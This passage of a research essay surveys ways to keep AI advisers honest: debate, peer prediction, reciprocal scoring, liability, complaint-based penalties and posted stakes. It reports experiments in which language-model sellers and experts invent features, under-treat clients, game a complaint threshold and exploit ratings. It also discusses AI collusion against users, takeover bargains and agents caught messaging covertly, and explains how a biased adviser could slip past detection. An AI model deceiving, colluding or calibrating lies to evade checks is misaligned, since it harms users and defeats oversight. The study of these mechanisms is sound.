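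Suppose the adviser raises each figure slightly if some hidden fact is true and lowers it if the fact is false. As long as the shift stays below 1/(16d), or about 0.04 points, the adviser wins almost as often as it would without the shift. Each step reveals very little, but the hints add up in proportion to

(size of the shift)² × (number of steps),

until the record has revealed the hidden fact. At 0.04 points per step this would take millions of steps, so in this model the risk comes from very long records. The calculation measures only how much information the record contains, and a judge might not notice it or might not be misled by it.

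Holland and colleagues propose letting the cross-examiner claim that the adviser's figures have shifted in one direction over the last W steps, as well as dispute a single step. Random errors tend to cancel when averaged but a constant shift remains, so the judge can detect a shift of 1/(d√W). They prove that an honest adviser with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an adviser that shifts its figures by this much wins less than 1% of the time.

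A window of 256 steps is enough to catch a shift of 1/(16d). Catching a shift a tenth as large takes 25,600 steps, and the judge has to check every one, which is the kind of work debate was meant to avoid. The test also detects drift in only one direction, so an adviser could try to escape it by raising some figures and lowering others in a pattern. In the bridge example, there may be no wrong figures to find, because the adviser can mislead just by choosing which true things to mention.

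## Comparing advisers' answers, shared errors and collusion

Debate needs a judge who can check the last disputed step. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which needs no such judge. It scores an adviser by how much its answer helps to predict another adviser's answer, so nobody has to know the truth. This is meant to reward honesty because honest answers to the same question all depend on the facts, while an uncoordinated lie is little help in predicting other advisers' answers.

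### A score that needs no answer key

In one version, an "expert", who need not know the answer, estimates how likely adviser B is to give the answer it gave, first without seeing adviser A's answer and then after seeing it. A's score is

log P(B's answer | A's answer) − log P(B's answer).

The score is positive if A's answer made B's less surprising.

Suppose 10% of investment funds are fraudulent. Two advisers, A and B, examine a fund separately, and each one's evidence is right 80% of the time. If B is honest, it reports fraud in 26% of cases. When A's evidence points to fraud, the chance that B reports fraud rises to 38%, so B will still probably report "sound". A scheme that paid only for agreement would therefore push A to report "sound" too.

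The formula corrects for this by rewarding agreement more when the answer is unexpected. If A reports fraud, it earns 0.39 when B agrees and loses 0.18 when B doesn't, an average gain of 0.037. If A hides its evidence and says "sound", it earns only 0.06 when B agrees, because B's answer was predictable. Its average loss is then 0.036.

That calculation assumes that B is honest and the expert knows it. Other patterns of behaviour are possible.

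| What both advisers do | Average score if the expert knows this | Average score if the expert assumes honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Report their evidence | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Report the opposite of their evidence | 0.013 | 0.17 |
| Always say "sound" | 0 | 0.06 |
| Always say "fraud" | 0 | 0.39 |

If the expert knows how the advisers behave, every row is an equilibrium. Two consistent liars predict each other as well as two honest advisers do, and an adviser whose partner always says "sound" gains nothing by saying anything else. The problem is worse if the expert wrongly assumes the advisers are honest, because they then earn about 29 times as much by calling every fund fraudulent as by telling the truth.

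People do find such equilibria. Lehmann (2024) describes a 2014 experiment in which online workers repeatedly played a simple peer prediction game. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, and were less truthful than workers paid a flat fee. The game was unusually easy to exploit, and the flat fee had an advantage because honesty took no effort. But after reviewing more than 25 schemes of this kind in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann finds the evidence for them generally weak and doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business.

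The schemes also assume that an adviser wants only the reward and doesn't care what the user decides. Suppose adviser A would earn a $10,000 commission by calling a fraudulent fund sound. Honesty earns 0.073 points more than the lie, so the user would have to pay about $138,000 per point to outweigh the commission. An honest adviser would then collect about $1,900 per fund on average.

Lehmann recommends scoring answers directly against the truth where it is available, because an adviser's best answer then doesn't depend on what others say. Direct scoring still rewards honesty when checks are rare, as long as there is some chance of a check. Peer prediction is therefore most useful for questions that nobody can check in time.

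### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several models answer the same question. For every pair of answers, a small language model acting as the expert estimates the probability of one answer with and without access to the other. Each model's score is how much its answer improves these predictions on average.

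A better-informed model should score higher because its answer helps the expert predict the other models' answers, including their mistakes. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where other people will go wrong, while someone who falls for the trick cannot predict the right answer.

The first theorem assumes that all the models and experts share a prior, meaning that before seeing the evidence on a question, they hold the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. Under this assumption, honest answers are an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average reward. Another equilibrium may give the same reward, as the reversed answers in the fund example show.

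The second theorem allows priors to differ if they are independent draws from one population and don't differ too much. Honesty is then within ε of being each model's best choice, provided there are at least

(16(I + L)/ε) × log((I + L)/ε + |A|/δ)

models and as many experts. I limits how strongly one answer can bear on another, L limits how far priors differ, |A| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With I and L both 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and four possible answers, this comes to about 1,500 models. For free text of up to about a thousand characters it exceeds a million.

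The experiments used far fewer. In the training test, four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, answered each question, and one had instructions to deceive. The expert had 135 million parameters. Qiu and colleagues first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over low-scoring ones, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

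Deception also became easier to detect as the answering models grew larger relative to the expert. A model that judged answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, but peer prediction worked well even when the deceptive models were over 100 times as large as the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely on the answers it reads, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more and earns a worse score. An able expert can mostly work out the answer alone, so another model's answer barely affects its prediction.

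The trend held for Wen and colleagues' model, which had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human ratings. But in a separate test of whether scores matched correctness, peer prediction with a 7-billion-parameter expert gave slightly higher scores to wrong answers (a correlation of −0.16), while a direct judge of the same size gave higher scores to right ones (0.24). So peer prediction suits cases where every trustworthy judge is much weaker than the advisers.

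Its reliability varied even then. When the researchers compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model, the honest one scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on which models they paired. At 80%, about four independent questions would identify the honest version with odds of 20 to 1, but at 44% the method tends to favour the deceptive version. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities, and negative in general knowledge.

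Most of these tests had an honest majority. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, peer prediction penalised deception when one of four models was deceptive but rewarded it when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, it still favoured honesty when two were deceptive and gave mixed results when three were. Peer prediction can therefore help honest advisers stay dominant in a market, but it could entrench deceptive advisers if they are the majority.

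### Paying for long-range forecasts now

Reciprocal scoring applies the same idea to forecasts whose outcomes may be decades away. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose recruiting forecasters with excellent records, dividing them into separate teams and paying each forecaster for coming close to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to research the question carefully, the best way to predict its median is to do the same.

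They illustrate the risk with three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if they all give the same figure. A lazy guess is 0, a quick web search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling suggests 500 million. Agreement on any of these figures is an equilibrium. But if one forecaster always does the serious modelling and the others know it, 500 million is the only equilibrium left. As in the reputation models, one reliably honest participant changes what self-interested ones do.

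Private information is harder to handle. A forecaster who has read an obscure foreign article has no reason to use it if the other team has probably missed it. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend large teams. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams don't solve the problem if the opponents are 50 copies of one model, because the copies would probably all find the article or all miss it.

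In a trial with 1,284 people and ten short-range questions, the researchers told one group that prizes depended on accuracy, a second that they depended on closeness to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third that they were random. The groups' median errors were, in that order, 0.53, 0.52 and 0.34 standard deviations below the random-prize group's average error, which a few very bad forecasts pulled above that group's median. On a broader measure that included the forecasters' uncertainty, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring against outcomes but better than random prizes.

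Lehmann points out that these participants were predicting people they probably thought more accurate than themselves, and that the superforecasters were competing on real outcomes. Two equally skilled groups that predict only each other have less reason to treat the other group's forecast as a proxy for the truth. In a second study, two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Their median estimates were fairly similar, but nobody could observe what would have happened under the policies not chosen, so the agreement doesn't show that either team was right.

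Reciprocal scoring can reward forecasters before the outcome is known, which matters most for forecasts of disaster. A forecaster who expects payment only after the event has little reason to warn of a catastrophe that would make the money worthless. A score available this month avoids that problem, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence about which forecast is right. The 2022 forecasting tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions, and the median superforecaster still put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, against 3% for AI specialists. A user whose advisers disagree about what will happen in five years would get more careful forecasts from both, but would still not know which one to believe.

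### When advisers make the same mistakes

These comparisons all depend on the advisers being independent. Suppose three advisers each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, exactly two err 9.6% of the time and all three err 0.8% of the time, so the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. If their errors always coincide, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and the second and third advisers add nothing.

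Most real cases lie in between. If the three advisers share a single source and err together on 40% of questions, and err independently on the rest, the majority is wrong 14.2% of the time. Adding more advisers of the same kind lowers this towards 8% but no further, because they would still share the source on 40% of questions. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) similarly proves that when language models' errors are all equally correlated, a group's error rate can level off above zero as the group grows.

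Language models' errors are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. On another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies. Two models from Google and Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, so comparing their answers would have exposed almost none of those errors.

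Accurate models agree often simply because they are right, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured agreement beyond that level:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

For example, two independent models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on 65% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, the measure is 0.42. The full version uses the probabilities that models give to each option. Across 130 models, similarity rose with ability.

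AI judges also favour models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues found this bias in all nine judges they tested, even after controlling for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

Newer results give no sign that the problem is going away. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 frontier models were all wrong together on 3.0% of a set of hard questions and 3.3% of an easier mix. From the correlations between pairs of models (0.38 and 0.46), we would expect only 0.5% and 0.1%. Some of these questions may have a wrong answer key, which would make every good model look mistaken. Still, a user who relied on how often pairs of advisers err together would badly underestimate how often all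 of them do.

A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions about Colombian law, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A scheme that rewarded agreement would often have penalised the models that were right.

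Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If three forecasters are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts cuts the expected squared error by 53% at a correlation of 0.2, which is within the human range, but by only 15% at 0.77. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the median human forecast in the 2022 tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual ones.

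Answers from different models are still more independent than repeated answers from the same model. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unfamiliar quantities. Across four data sets, errors correlated at 0.73 to 0.91 between two answers from the same model, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 between answers from different models.

Comparing advisers' answers is more useful for deciding which questions to investigate than for deciding which answer is right. With the three independent advisers, a user who investigated every disagreement and always found the truth would be wrong only when all three erred, which is 0.8% of the time, compared with 10.4% under majority vote. However, the user would have to investigate 48% of questions. If the advisers' errors always coincided, they would never disagree, and comparing their answers would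 reveal none of the errors.

### Would advisers report one another?

Advisers can agree on a falsehood by accident, through shared errors, or on purpose, through collusion. The LessWrong thread that proposed choice among advisers also proposed a defence against collusion. Personal AI representatives could all monitor one another, even if they hated their users. The first to act against its user would be deleted, those that reported it with proof would be rewarded, and those that provably stayed silent would be penalised. The proposal relies on coordination being difficult for the AIs.

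Suppose 20 advisers each get 100 from a plot if all of them keep quiet. An adviser that reports the plot gets 30, and silent ones get nothing if anyone reports. An adviser does better by keeping quiet only if the chance that all 19 others do so is above 30%. If they decide independently, each must be at least 94% likely to keep quiet. With 100 advisers, the figure is 98.8%.

Having more advisers therefore helps, but universal silence is still an equilibrium, as is universal reporting, because successful collusion is worth 100 to each adviser and the reward for reporting is only 30. A reward above 100 would make silence unprofitable, but users may be unable to offer a group of very capable AIs anything worth as much to them as a successful takeover. Rewards for reporting also invite false accusations, so someone has to check the proof, as the verifier did in the experiment that trained a monitor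 alongside an agent.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, made the best-known case that collusion among AI systems is avoidable, and restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and can succeed without everyone's cooperation. Designers can reverse each of these conditions by using many systems with different training and opposing tasks, restricting the channels between them, and giving each one a fixed model with no memory of earlier problems. Any one critic could then expose a deceptive answer. Drexler adds that developers have practical reasons to build systems this way, since varied proposals and independent critics also improve answers.

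This argument applies to systems that somebody designs as a whole. In an open market, no user decides how many developers there are or what their models have in common, and the measurements of shared errors suggest that the models vary less than the number of brands implies. Some of the conditions also weaken the discipline that competition provides, because an adviser with no memory and no future dealings can't build up trust with other advisers but also has no future business to lose.

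Critics on LessWrong object that 20 systems much smarter than we are would notice that they all do better by cooperating. Without communicating, they might predict one another's decisions well enough to cooperate only with those that would cooperate in return. Different aims would not prevent this, because two AIs that each want control of the future could prefer to remove humans and toss a coin for control rather than let humans switch them both off. Only AIs with exactly opposed aims would have nothing to gain from such a bargain, and nobody knows how to give AIs such precise aims.

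Defenders reply that ruling out a promising approach requires something like a theorem, not just a general appeal to the systems' intelligence. Nobody has proved that capable systems must collude, or that they can't. The number of systems may matter. One commenter accepted the case for large, carefully designed groups but thought two unconstrained debaters would almost certainly collude once they became superintelligent.

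*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found supposedly isolated agents communicating on an unsanctioned message board, even though restricted communication might seem the easiest condition for designers to control.

Milder collusion may not need any messages. In the earlier example with two drug companies, neither company's adviser gains if the other's drug goes to the wrong patients, so each has a reason to expose the other. But if a cheap generic would be best, both companies gain when neither adviser mentions it, and each adviser can see this without asking the other. A reward for reporting would do little here, because an adviser that leaves something out makes no false statement for the others to report.

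## Liability, penalties and posted stakes

If both drug companies' advisers profit by leaving out the cheap generic, a doctor gains nothing by switching between them. A penalty can still make deception or silence unprofitable. A penalty of F deters a lie that brings in g if

p × F > g,

where p is the chance that the adviser ends up paying. Take the adviser that could gain an extra 50 by steering a client into an overpriced fund. If half of such lies lead to a penalty, it must exceed 100. If only 1% do, it must exceed 5,000. Unlike the threat of losing clients, this can restrain an adviser with no future business to protect.

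Honest advisers fail some checks too, so they also pay. Suppose users check a share k of all advice and charge F for each failed check. Honest advice fails with probability a and a lie with probability b. Lying then raises the adviser's expected bill by k × (b − a) × F, so F must be at least g / (k × (b − a)). At that level, each piece of honest advice costs the adviser an average of

g × a / (b − a).

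If users check 5% of advice, and honest advice fails 10% of checks (a = 0.10) while lies fail 40% (b = 0.40), the penalty must be about 3,333 to deter lying. An honest adviser then pays an average of about 17 per piece of advice. If lies fail only 15% of checks, the penalty rises to 20,000 and the honest adviser pays an average of 100, twice what the lie would have earned. Checking more advice allows a smaller penalty but doesn't change the honest adviser's average payment.

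Users could compensate advisers for the cost with a higher fixed fee. Honest and deceptive advisers would both receive it, so it would not weaken the deterrent. But a single fee would overpay advisers who stick to easy questions and underpay those who take on hard ones.

### Services that buyers cannot judge

A credence good is a service whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after receiving it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. A shopper can inspect a coat before buying it and judge a wine by drinking it, but a driver whose car runs again after a repair still doesn't know whether it needed the new part.

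Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, distinguish three kinds of fraud in such markets. Under-treatment leaves the problem unsolved, over-treatment does more than the problem requires, and overcharging is billing for work the seller didn't do. They cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

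Much AI advice is a credence good. A client who sets up a holding company on an adviser's recommendation may see the tax office accept the accounts, but never learn that a simple tax return would have done just as well.

Competition can help if buyers get some sign of quality before they buy. *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers* (Wolitzky, 2026) models sellers who all charge the same fixed price and choose their product's quality, while buyers see a noisy signal of that quality. A seller who cuts quality is less likely to produce the best signal, and this matters more when it has many rivals. Buyers can therefore accept weaker signals when there are more sellers, and they walk away less often. But if the signals are too noisy, nobody buys, however many sellers compete.

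For example, suppose good advice is worth 10, bad advice is worth nothing and every adviser charges 5, so buyers need at least an even chance of good advice. Suppose also that giving good advice with probability q costs an adviser 6q². Wolitzky's condition then rules out trade unless the most favourable signal is more than 13 times as likely with good advice as with bad.

### Experts played by people and by language models

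In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had language models play a market game that Dulleck and colleagues had used to test credence goods. Four experts compete for four consumers. Each consumer's problem is equally likely to be big or small, and only the experts can tell which. An expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only small problems. A solution is worth 10 to the consumer. Experts post a price for each treatment, and a consumer who chooses an expert must accept whatever treatment and bill the expert gives. Consumers who choose no expert receive 1.6.

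With no further rule, a selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) surveys theory in which either of two rules could solve this problem.

One rule, verifiability, lets consumers see which treatment they received, so experts must charge the matching price. If the cheap treatment costs an expert 2 to provide and the expensive one costs 6, an expert who charges 3 and 7 earns 1 either way and has no reason to choose the wrong one. An AI adviser that earns the same whatever it recommends is in a similar position. The other rule, liability, requires experts to solve the consumer's problem.

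Dulleck and colleagues ran the game with 936 students over 16 rounds. When sellers competed without liability or verifiability, the market achieved only 13% of the possible gains from trade. The figure was 14% when buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, 34% with verifiability and 92% with liability. Competition increased trade and lowered prices compared with giving each buyer a single seller, but it didn't make the market more efficient when neither rule applied.

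Erlei and Meub gave all eight roles to GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. In one-round markets with no rule, consumers always stayed out unless the researchers had told the experts to maximise the combined payoff of expert and consumer. Over 16 rounds, the experts cut their prices and most consumers entered. The table shows how often consumers with big problems received the cheap treatment in the 16-round markets with competing experts.

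| Market | People | GPT-5.1, no stated goal | GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 73% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| No rule, sellers recognisable | 64% | 87% | 100% | 5% |
| Verifiability | 53% | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| Verifiability, sellers recognisable | 36% | 99% | 100% | 2% |

GPT-5.1 cheated more than people did unless it had instructions to care about the consumer. Erlei and Meub attribute the persistent fraud to the AI consumers, which entered the market when prices were low enough and largely ignored the incentives those prices gave the experts. The AI consumers also tended to choose the same experts, so an expert with any customers typically served about three of the four, compared with about 1.5 in the human markets. A user who sends an AI agent to choose an adviser could have the same problem.

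Reputation had mixed effects on income. When experts were told to maximise their own payoff, making them recognisable reduced the market's total income over 16 rounds from $244 to $156. Consumers' income fell from $160 to $55, about half of the $102 they could have had by staying out of the market. When experts had no stated goal, making them recognisable raised total income from $234 to $322 and consumers' income from $103 to $184.

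These differences in income are probably weak evidence about the effect of reputation. The self-interested experts gave everyone the cheap treatment whether or not consumers could recognise them, so the fall in income cannot be due to worse treatment. The reported incomes imply that 69% of the treated consumers had small problems in the markets without reputation, but only 47% in those with it, although the design called for half in both. For experts with no stated goal, the figures are about 63% and 73%. If half the problems had been small throughout, with the same prices and treatments, reputation would have raised total income by about 6% with self-interested experts and 18% with experts given no stated goal. The rates of under-treatment are therefore a better guide to reputation's effect than the incomes.

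Telling the experts to care about others nearly eliminated under-treatment, but consumers don't write those instructions. A company selling advice would have to give its own model that goal, which could be expensive. Erlei and Meub told some experts to maximise the combined payoff, and those experts set prices so low that they lost about $60 per market over the 16 rounds without verifiability.

Liability brought every consumer into the market, partly because the software removed the option of leaving a big problem unsolved. Experts with selfish instructions or no stated goal kept overcharging. Erlei and Meub tested liability only in one-round markets. In real life, an adviser can break the rule and hope nobody proves it, so the strength of liability depends on the chance of proof multiplied by the damages.

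### A penalty based on complaints

A marketplace that cannot prove fraud may still be able to use complaints to penalise sellers. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated an online market in which language models wrote product listings. The platform received only complaints and never found out which claims were true. Some misled buyers never complained, and some satisfied buyers complained by mistake.

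Telling the sellers to be honest did not work well. They were instructed to list only genuine features, but under pressure to beat competitors, between 63% and 80% of the features they added were false, depending on the model and the type of pressure. Yang and colleagues tried six wordings of the instruction. Only a warning about complaints and penalties made much difference, and only for two of the four models.

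However, the prompts conflicted. One made beating competitors the seller's only objective, and another included an instruction to ignore generic disclaimers. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a company demands sales and adds honesty as a secondary rule. Erlei and Meub's fairness instruction changed the goal, which may be why it worked so much better.

Invented features also attracted AI buyers. Yang and colleagues asked four models to choose between an honest listing and one for the same product with invented features. Three models chose the false listing at least 95% of the time, and the fourth chose it 80% to 99% of the time. The models saw no seller ratings and couldn't check the features, so the test measures only how much false claims add to a listing's appeal.

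The researchers' remedy is CARP, short for Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty. Each seller has a rating r between 0 and 1, and sellers with lower ratings attract fewer buyers. In each round the rating recovers slightly and then falls by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the seller's complaint rate, τ is the rate that the platform forgives, and c sets the overall severity.

Forgiving some complaints protects honest sellers. In the simulation, about 5% of satisfied buyers complained by mistake, and the platform forgave complaint rates of up to 7.5%. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 96% under three standard reputation rules and 91% under a flat penalty. Without forgiveness, they kept only 89% under CARP.

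The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty grow with the seller's rating. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so the same lies produce fewer complaints. They set λ at about 3.6, which makes the penalty for a given excess of complaints 4.6 times as large at the top rating as at the bottom. The value of λ is an assumption, because the platform can't observe how much less closely buyers examine claims from sellers they trust.

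CARP protected buyers partly by sending them away from low-rated sellers, but on its own it barely changed what the sellers wrote. Sellers became more honest only when the researchers also used a note to tell a seller, after its rating fell, that its last change to the listing was hurting it. When the note stayed in the seller's memory, the penalty and the note together cut the share of false additions by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that invented most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. A note of similar length about general working methods had no effect.

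A company would have to add this note to its own seller, which it might do if lying was costing it sales. A more capable model might work out the connection without the note, but it could then also work out how many lies the platform would tolerate.

### How much a careful liar can hide

A perfect gamer would lie just enough to keep its complaint rate at the forgiven level. If misled buyers complain with probability d and satisfied ones with probability s, the share of its added claims that it can invent without penalty is

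(τ − s) / (d − s).

With s at 5% and τ at 7.5%, this gives the following results.

| Chance that a misled buyer complains | Share of added claims that can be false |
|---|---|
| 60% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 7.5% or less | 100% |

In the last row, even a seller that invents everything draws no more complaints than the platform forgives, so the penalty no longer works. Lowering τ would help only until it reached the honest sellers' own complaint rate. Pension advice could easily fall in this row, because a misled client may see nothing to complain about for decades.

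Trusted sellers could reach this point first. Suppose misled buyers complain 30% of the time about a seller with the lowest rating. If trust reduces complaints by the factor of 4.6 that Yang and colleagues assume, buyers would complain 6.5% of the time about a seller with the highest rating. That is below the forgiven 7.5%, so a top-rated seller could invent every added claim without penalty. The higher severity would not help, because it multiplies only the excess over 7.5%, which is zero here.

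When Yang and colleagues told the models in the experiment about the forgiven level and asked them to stay just below it, the models overshot, and 47% to 77% of the claims they added were false. They misled 24% to 35% of buyers, compared with about 2% for a perfect gamer on the simulation's standard settings. In those settings, a more capable liar would do less harm than a clumsy one but would keep its good rating indefinitely.

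The models tested were small or older, including GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, and the markets lasted only five or six rounds. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a current model could find the forgiven level by experimenting over thousands of sales.

### Claims with money behind them

A stake is money that a seller puts up when making a claim and loses if someone shows the claim to be false. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested stakes in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played all ten sellers and all ten buyers.

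They first studied a market with ratings but no stakes and asked the sellers about five ways to exploit the ratings. Each question offered two options, one exploitative and one honest or cautious.

| Exploit | What the seller would do | Answers choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Switch to low quality in the final round | 100% |
| Re-entry | Start again under a new identity to erase bad ratings | 63.4% |
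| Initial window | Sell low quality before buyers know its history | 43.4% |
| Value imbalance | Cut prices to gain a high rating quickly, perhaps to exploit it later | 23.2% |
| Rating lag | Cheat while bad ratings are not yet visible | 16.2% |

Each seller answered in all ten rounds, so the percentages are shares of answers, not of sellers. They also depend on what the questions suggested. The exit question asked sellers to imagine that the market was about to close and delete their ratings, and the re-entry question told them they already had many bad reviews for fraud. The sellers did act on some of these ideas, re-entering the market an average of 10.6 times per run.

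Lei and colleagues then compared this market with one where sellers could also stake money on their claims. A high-quality product costs $4 to make and sells for $8, for a profit of $4. A low-quality one costs $2, so a seller who passes it off as high quality makes $6. A seller can attach an $8 stake to a claim of high quality. The buyer learns the true quality after the purchase and can then pay $1 to challenge the claim, winning the stake if the claim was false.

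If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, the seller's average profit from it is 6 − 8p. This is less than the honest profit of 4 if p is above 1/4, which is also the threshold in the paper's appendix. But that threshold compares single sales, and sellers have only $18 a round for production, enough for nine counterfeits or four high-quality products. Nine counterfeits earn 9 × (6 − 8p) and four honest products earn 16, so between these two plans, a seller would expect the honest one to be more profitable only if it expected buyers to challenge more than 53% of its false claims.

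With stakes available, counterfeit sales fell from an average of 45.8 to 14.0 per run, or from 13% to 3% of all sales. Total profits rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and buyers' total gains nearly doubled, from $776 to $1,485.

There is no sign that any seller lost a stake. The remaining counterfeits earned their sellers exactly $6 each, and the buyers' gains equal what they would have been if no challenge had succeeded. The threat in their instructions may have been enough to deter sellers, or they may have sold their counterfeits without a stake. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that buyers would challenge often enough to make the threat credible.

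Sellers could easily avoid the system, because stakes were voluntary and buyers bought everything on sale. A calculating seller would have offered only counterfeits, without stakes. Because everything sold, bad ratings did not reduce sellers' income, so the experiment compared stakes with a rating system that carried no penalty.

Lei and colleagues show how stakes should work in theory when buyers are more careful. If buyers reject any claim of high quality made without a stake, honest sellers will post one because they expect to get it back. A seller who lies loses $2 on the sale if the buyer challenges the claim. The stake then makes the claim informative, because without it a false claim would carry no penalty.

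The size of the effect is uncertain because each condition had only five runs and the number of counterfeits without stakes varied widely between parts of the study. Without stakes, sellers listed an average of 131.6 counterfeits in the runs with the interview questions, 45.8 in the main comparison, and 7.4 to 9.8 in runs where they could communicate and received messages about financial pressure. In those last runs, stakes nearly eliminated counterfeits when the message concerned platform fees or debts, but hardly reduced them when it warned of a price war (8.0 with stakes and 9.8 without).

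### Putting stakes behind advice

Buyers in TruthMarketTwin learn the quality of every product at no cost as soon as they have bought it, and consumers in Erlei and Meub's game learn at once whether the treatment solved their problem. But someone who follows advice about a pension, or drops a plan after a warning, may never learn whether the advice was sound. A stake gives people a reason to challenge a false claim only if they can recognise that it is false and prove it.

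For claims that will eventually be proved right or wrong, a stake holds up better under delay than the threat of losing clients. If the adviser pays the money into an account that earns interest, the stake is worth about as much today whether the verdict comes in one year or five. But stakes can tie up a lot of money. An adviser that gives 1,000 pieces of advice a month, each with a stake of 3,333 held for five years, would eventually have about 200 million tied up.

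Since users check only a few pieces of advice, one stake could back many of them, but it would not deter an adviser from lying in all of them at once. If a stake of 3,333 covered 1,000 clients, an adviser that gained 50 by deceiving each one would earn 50,000 and lose at most 3,333.

Someone must also decide what counts as a false claim. If an adviser loses its stake whenever its advice turns out badly, it is punished for honest mistakes, so good advisers may refuse difficult questions or charge a lot to answer them. Taking the stake only for dishonesty avoids this problem but requires evidence of what the adviser believed. A record of commissions could show that the adviser had a motive to lie, but would not prove that it lied.

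Omissions are easier to deal with. In the generic example, the doctor could ask each adviser to state that no cheaper drug would work as well, and to post a stake on it. The maker of the generic would then have both the evidence and a reason to challenge the statement. This works only if the doctor thinks to ask and rejects advisers who won't answer.

Finally, somebody must be able to pay the penalty. An AI adviser usually owns nothing, so the company that sells it has to pay, and that company's wealth limits the penalty. If a lie would bring in 1 million and there is a 5% chance of proving it, the penalty must exceed 20 million to deter the lie, and a company worth 10 million cannot pay that. An insurer could guarantee the rest, but it would need its own way of telling honest advisers from deceptive ones. No penalty can deter an AI system if a successful lie would put it beyond the reach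 of anyone who could collect.
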